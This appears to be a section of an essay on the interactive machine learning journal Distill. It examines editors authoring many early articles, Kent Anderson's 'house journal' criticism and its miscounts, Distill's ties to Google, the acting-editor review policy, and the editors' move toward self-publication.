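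TMLR has concentrated on the format. In November 2025 it introduced Beyond PDF, which lets authors submit papers as web pages with interactive figures and videos. Authors can now have such papers reviewed at an established machine learning journal, as they could at Distill. In *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), TMLR's editors-in-chief announced that from January 2027 they will actively encourage these submissions, and will relax the rule that hides authors' names from reviewers so that authors can submit public-facing work. Beyond PDF spares editors from running a separate journal for interactive articles, but authors still have to design the figures themselves or find someone who can.

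AI tools such as ViviDoc, a 2026 system that builds interactive documents, could take over much of the programming and drawing that Greydanus had to learn. TMLR's editors already expect more ambitious projects because AI lets authors do more with the same effort. If this applies to interactive articles too, the 100 hours could fall a lot, and an author could try three versions of a diagram before showing any to an editor.

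These tools don't supply the judgement about what to explain, or the understanding that authors gain by working it out. Goh might have missed the gaps in his own thinking about momentum if a program had produced a plausible diagram. Some authors already submit work that they can't explain. In September 2026 Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, took ten submissions that were heading for rejection without review and invited their authors to discuss them. Most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their papers. These were weak submissions rather than typical ones, but an editor who received an attractive interactive article from such an author would have to start by finding out whether the author understood it, which is a different kind of work from what Distill's mentors did.

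## Editors as authors and the question of independence

Seven of Distill's first ten articles had Olah or Carter as an author. Some critics took this as a sign that the journal existed to promote its editors, or Google, where they both worked. The editors thought it was a natural result of starting a journal for a kind of work that very few people did.

### Why editors wrote so many of the articles

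Distill needed people who did machine learning research and also enjoyed making interactive explanations. In their 2018 update, Distill's editors wrote that the pool of potential authors and editors was small. They thought covering only machine learning made it smaller, which was one reason they hoped to expand into other disciplines. The founders belonged to this pool, so if they had stopped writing for Distill, the journal would have lost two of its most willing authors.

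Authors also became editors, as Satyanarayan and probably Greydanus did. Distill recruited editors for new subjects this way too. It didn't normally review papers outside its existing subjects, but it made an exception for people who might become editors. The existing editors judged how well the candidate explained things, and an outside editor helped them judge the science. This was a sensible way to find a rare skill, but it also meant that many of the people judging articles knew the people writing them.

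### Anderson's count

In June 2018 Kent Anderson argued in The Scholarly Kitchen that Distill looked like a "house journal", a periodical that a company runs to publish its own research. He counted ten articles: seven papers, two commentaries and a visualisation. He wrote that of their 26 authors, 21 worked for Google and 12 had been editors of the journal.

Distill never had 12 editors. Anderson got that number by adding up author credits, six for Olah, five for Carter and one for Satyanarayan. Distill's contents page lists 28 credits for these ten articles, not 26, and they belong to 15 people. By Anderson's dates, Satyanarayan became an editor two months after his article came out.

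| Measure, for the first ten articles | Editors' share |
|---|---|
| Author credits, including Satyanarayan's | 12 of 28 |
| Author credits of people who were editors at the time | 11 of 28 |
| Different people, including Satyanarayan | 3 of 15 |
| Articles with Olah or Carter as an author | 7 of 10 |
| Articles with both as authors | 4 of 10 |

Anderson was wrong that nearly half of Distill's authors were editors, but the count by article is worse for Distill than the one he published. Editors decide whether to publish articles, and in seven cases out of ten, at least one of Distill's two editors had a personal stake in the decision. In four cases both did, which left no disinterested editor to make it.

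The editors' share fell as the journal grew. Leaving out editorials and counting each thread once, six of the 20 later entries on the contents page have Olah or Carter as an author. This somewhat understates the editors' part, because the Circuits thread contained several articles and the team had other members by then. Still, the drop from 70% to 30% suggests that the early figure was high in large part because the journal was new.

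### Distill and Google

Anderson's figure of 21 for Google must also refer to author credits, since only 15 people had written for the journal. By his account the three editors all worked at Google Brain, so the 21 include their 12 credits. Google employees also had 9 of the other 14 credits, so the company's dominance was not due only to two prolific editors.

He also reported that Google owned Distill's web domain. The journal's official publisher was the "Distill Working Group", but he could find no tax registration or other sign that the group existed as a separate legal body. He emailed the editors and a member of the advisory board about the journal, but nobody replied.

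In their launch post, Carter and Olah called Distill "an independent organization". Anderson thought this claim had no basis. In Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians*, the editors describe the working group only as machine learning researchers based mainly in San Francisco, and don't mention a company or charity. Anderson was right to object to the word "organization", at least in the legal sense.

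Other evidence also supports the claim that Google didn't control what Distill published. OpenAI and YC Research, which didn't belong to Google, also took part in the launch. DeepMind (2017), which did belong to Google's parent company, announced that it was sponsoring the Distill prize. Olah kept editing the journal after leaving Google for OpenAI, and a company would be unlikely to let someone at a competitor run its own journal.

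Anderson suspected that Google was hiding its role to avoid the legal responsibilities of a publisher. He had no direct evidence, and Google was not very secretive about Distill. Carter and Olah launched the journal on Google's research blog. A year later Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) promoted their new Distill article on the same blog in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which they signed as members of the Google Brain team. It seems more likely that two employees started a journal at work and never did the paperwork to separate it from their employer, although this is also a guess.

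When a reader pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had published house journals for decades, Anderson answered that those companies had put their names on the journals. This is a good point, because Distill's readers could see where each author worked but couldn't easily find out who owned the journal's web address.

Anderson advised the editors to separate Distill from Google and add an editorial board and a layer of management, so that it would seem "more like something worth our attention". But researchers were already reading and citing Distill without the board or the extra management, and established publishers could have learned something from that. His advice to separate from Google was better, because a journal can be widely read and still have a conflict of interest.

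### Who judged the editors' articles

Under Distill's rules, editors could take no part in reviewing an article that they had written or could not judge objectively. Because machine learning was a small field, editors expected to know some authors, and they had to disclose any prior relationship during the review. If there was a conflict of interest, someone from outside the team ran the review.

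At first the editors found these people through the steering committee. Ian Goodfellow handled the review of *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article on what individual parts of an image-recognition network respond to. The authors wrote that they "would not have been able to publish it without him". Three anonymous reviewers also commented. Carter wasn't an author, but he had given feedback on the design.

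Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) thanked Justin Gilmer for stepping in as acting editor for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Both of the journal's editors, Olah and Carter, were authors, so neither could have handled the article. Two of the three reviewers signed their reviews. Four months later Gilmer ran the review of *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018), which Olah had co-authored and for which Carter had given design advice.

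In August 2018 the editors made this practice a written policy, but they would now choose the acting editor themselves, without going through the steering committee. The acting editor had to belong to the relevant research community and be "at arm's length to the authors". The editors would record the acting editor's name in the review log and make it public if the article was published. The first article by Carter and Olah after this change, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), named Phillip Isola as acting editor. One of its three reviewers, David Bau, signed his review.

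### How much an acting editor could protect against

The policy prevented the most obvious abuse, editors accepting their own work. It also gave the acting editor a reason to be careful, because any weak article they accepted would be published with their name and a link to the reviews. The editors used outsiders even when they had a choice. Carter could have claimed to be independent on the two articles he had only advised on, but Goodfellow and Gilmer handled them instead.

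The weakness is that the editors chose who would judge them. The policy doesn't explicitly require an editor who is also an author to stay out of that choice. By 2019 Satyanarayan could have chosen Isola without involving Carter or Olah, but he had also commented on the draft, and the authors don't say who chose Isola. Under the earlier arrangement, a member of the steering committee had at least stood between the editors and the person judging them. The new policy was more open, since it guaranteed readers would learn the acting editor's name, but it was probably less independent.

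The editors also didn't define "arm's length". Goodfellow and Olah had written a 2015 paper on Google's TensorFlow software with 38 other people, a fairly weak connection. Gilmer had written a 2017 paper with Martin Wattenberg, who commented on a draft of the *Building Blocks* article, and the article cites two of Gilmer's own papers. None of this suggests that Goodfellow or Gilmer was biased. In a small field, most people qualified to judge an article will have some such connection, and a journal that ruled them all out would struggle to find anyone competent. But the two of them worked in the same field as the authors and had some reason to stay on good terms with them.

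It would help to know whether an acting editor ever rejected an editor's article. Distill promised to name acting editors only when it published the article, so all the known cases are acceptances.

Acting editors also judged one article at a time and had no say in the journal's overall direction. All four articles described here are about visualising what happens inside image-recognition networks, which was Olah's research programme. Every decision may have been fair, but the editors' interests could still shape the journal because they submitted so much of the work.

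### The editors' defence

By 2021 the editors were tired of the accusation, and in the hiatus notice they argued that the articles they had written were one of the good things about the journal. Each had taken an immense amount of work and tried something new in scientific publishing. They suspected, from the number of readers and the friendly comments they received, that there were many satisfied readers for every critic.

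This is a good argument that the articles were worth publishing, but it doesn't answer Anderson's complaint, which was about who made the decision. Readers can enjoy an article without knowing whether an outsider's article of the same quality would have been accepted.

The editors were more convincing about the harm the suspicion had done. They had avoided publishing several of their own articles because of how it would look, even though they thought readers would value them. They didn't name the articles, so nobody else can judge the loss. But if they were right about the quality, the journal was keeping good explanations from its readers to protect its claim to independence. They concluded that a structure might not be good if it turns "a public good into an appearance of corruption".

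The problem was harder when editors were offered co-authorship because of their mentoring. They thought accepting would be healthy in many ways, since it would reward someone who had spent tens of hours improving another person's work. But even if another editor took over the decision, accepting would add to the number of articles with editors as authors, which critics were already complaining about.

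This also shows a flaw in Anderson's method that correcting the numbers doesn't fix. The method counts author credits, so it misses an editor who rewrites half an article but declines the credit. Goh's article on momentum is one of only three among the first ten without Olah or Carter as an author, yet both had helped extensively with the draft. A rule that applies mainly to authors can miss this kind of involvement too. Distill's rule did cover any editor who was "unable to be objective", but editors would have had to recognise this in themselves after weeks of helping someone they wanted to succeed.

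Distill could have partly addressed this by listing editors' contributions on each article, separately from authorship. That would have given the editors some credit and let readers see how much the editors had been involved.

### Publishing without a journal

The editors' solution was to stop using the journal to judge articles. They expected most articles to be self-published in future, on separate websites or on a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv", a version of the arXiv preprint server for interactive work.

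The editors first had to explain what would replace Distill as a neutral venue. Most of its articles had several authors, often from different institutions, and Olah had pointed out in 2017 that a personal or company blog doesn't suit such articles. arXiv usually solves this problem for ordinary papers, but they noted that it only supported PDFs.

David Ha, who had co-authored one of Distill's first articles, and his collaborators had found a simpler answer by publishing their article on "world models" on its own website, using Distill's free template and GitHub's web hosting. Because the article had its own site, it didn't seem to belong to any one author or institution. Authors who do this can publish as soon as they are ready, in any format, without having to fit an existing journal's scope.

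Self-publishing also removes the accusation of corruption, because there are no editors to favour their own work and the authors don't claim that anyone independent approved it. This was probably a better arrangement for Olah and Carter than running a journal and finding someone to judge their work, since they could already find readers and knowledgeable colleagues to comment on their drafts.

But readers lose the protection of an editor who can reject an article, as Isola and Gilmer could have done with the ones they handled. A colleague who comments on a self-published draft can only give advice. Authors also decide whether anyone else sees the comments, and they can choose colleagues who are likely to agree with them. After publication they control the page, so they can ignore a serious criticism that Distill's editors could have displayed in the margin. A separate website doesn't favor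 any one author, but it isn't independent of them. If they all work for the same company, the site offers less protection against the company's influence than Distill did, and its neutral-looking address may make that influence harder to notice.

The editors mentioned that self-publication might be combined with forms of review that don't depend on a publisher. Someone unconnected with the authors could then choose the reviewers and publish the reviews, whether or not the authors liked them. That would be more independent than Distill's policy on acting editors, but the editors didn't suggest who would organise it.
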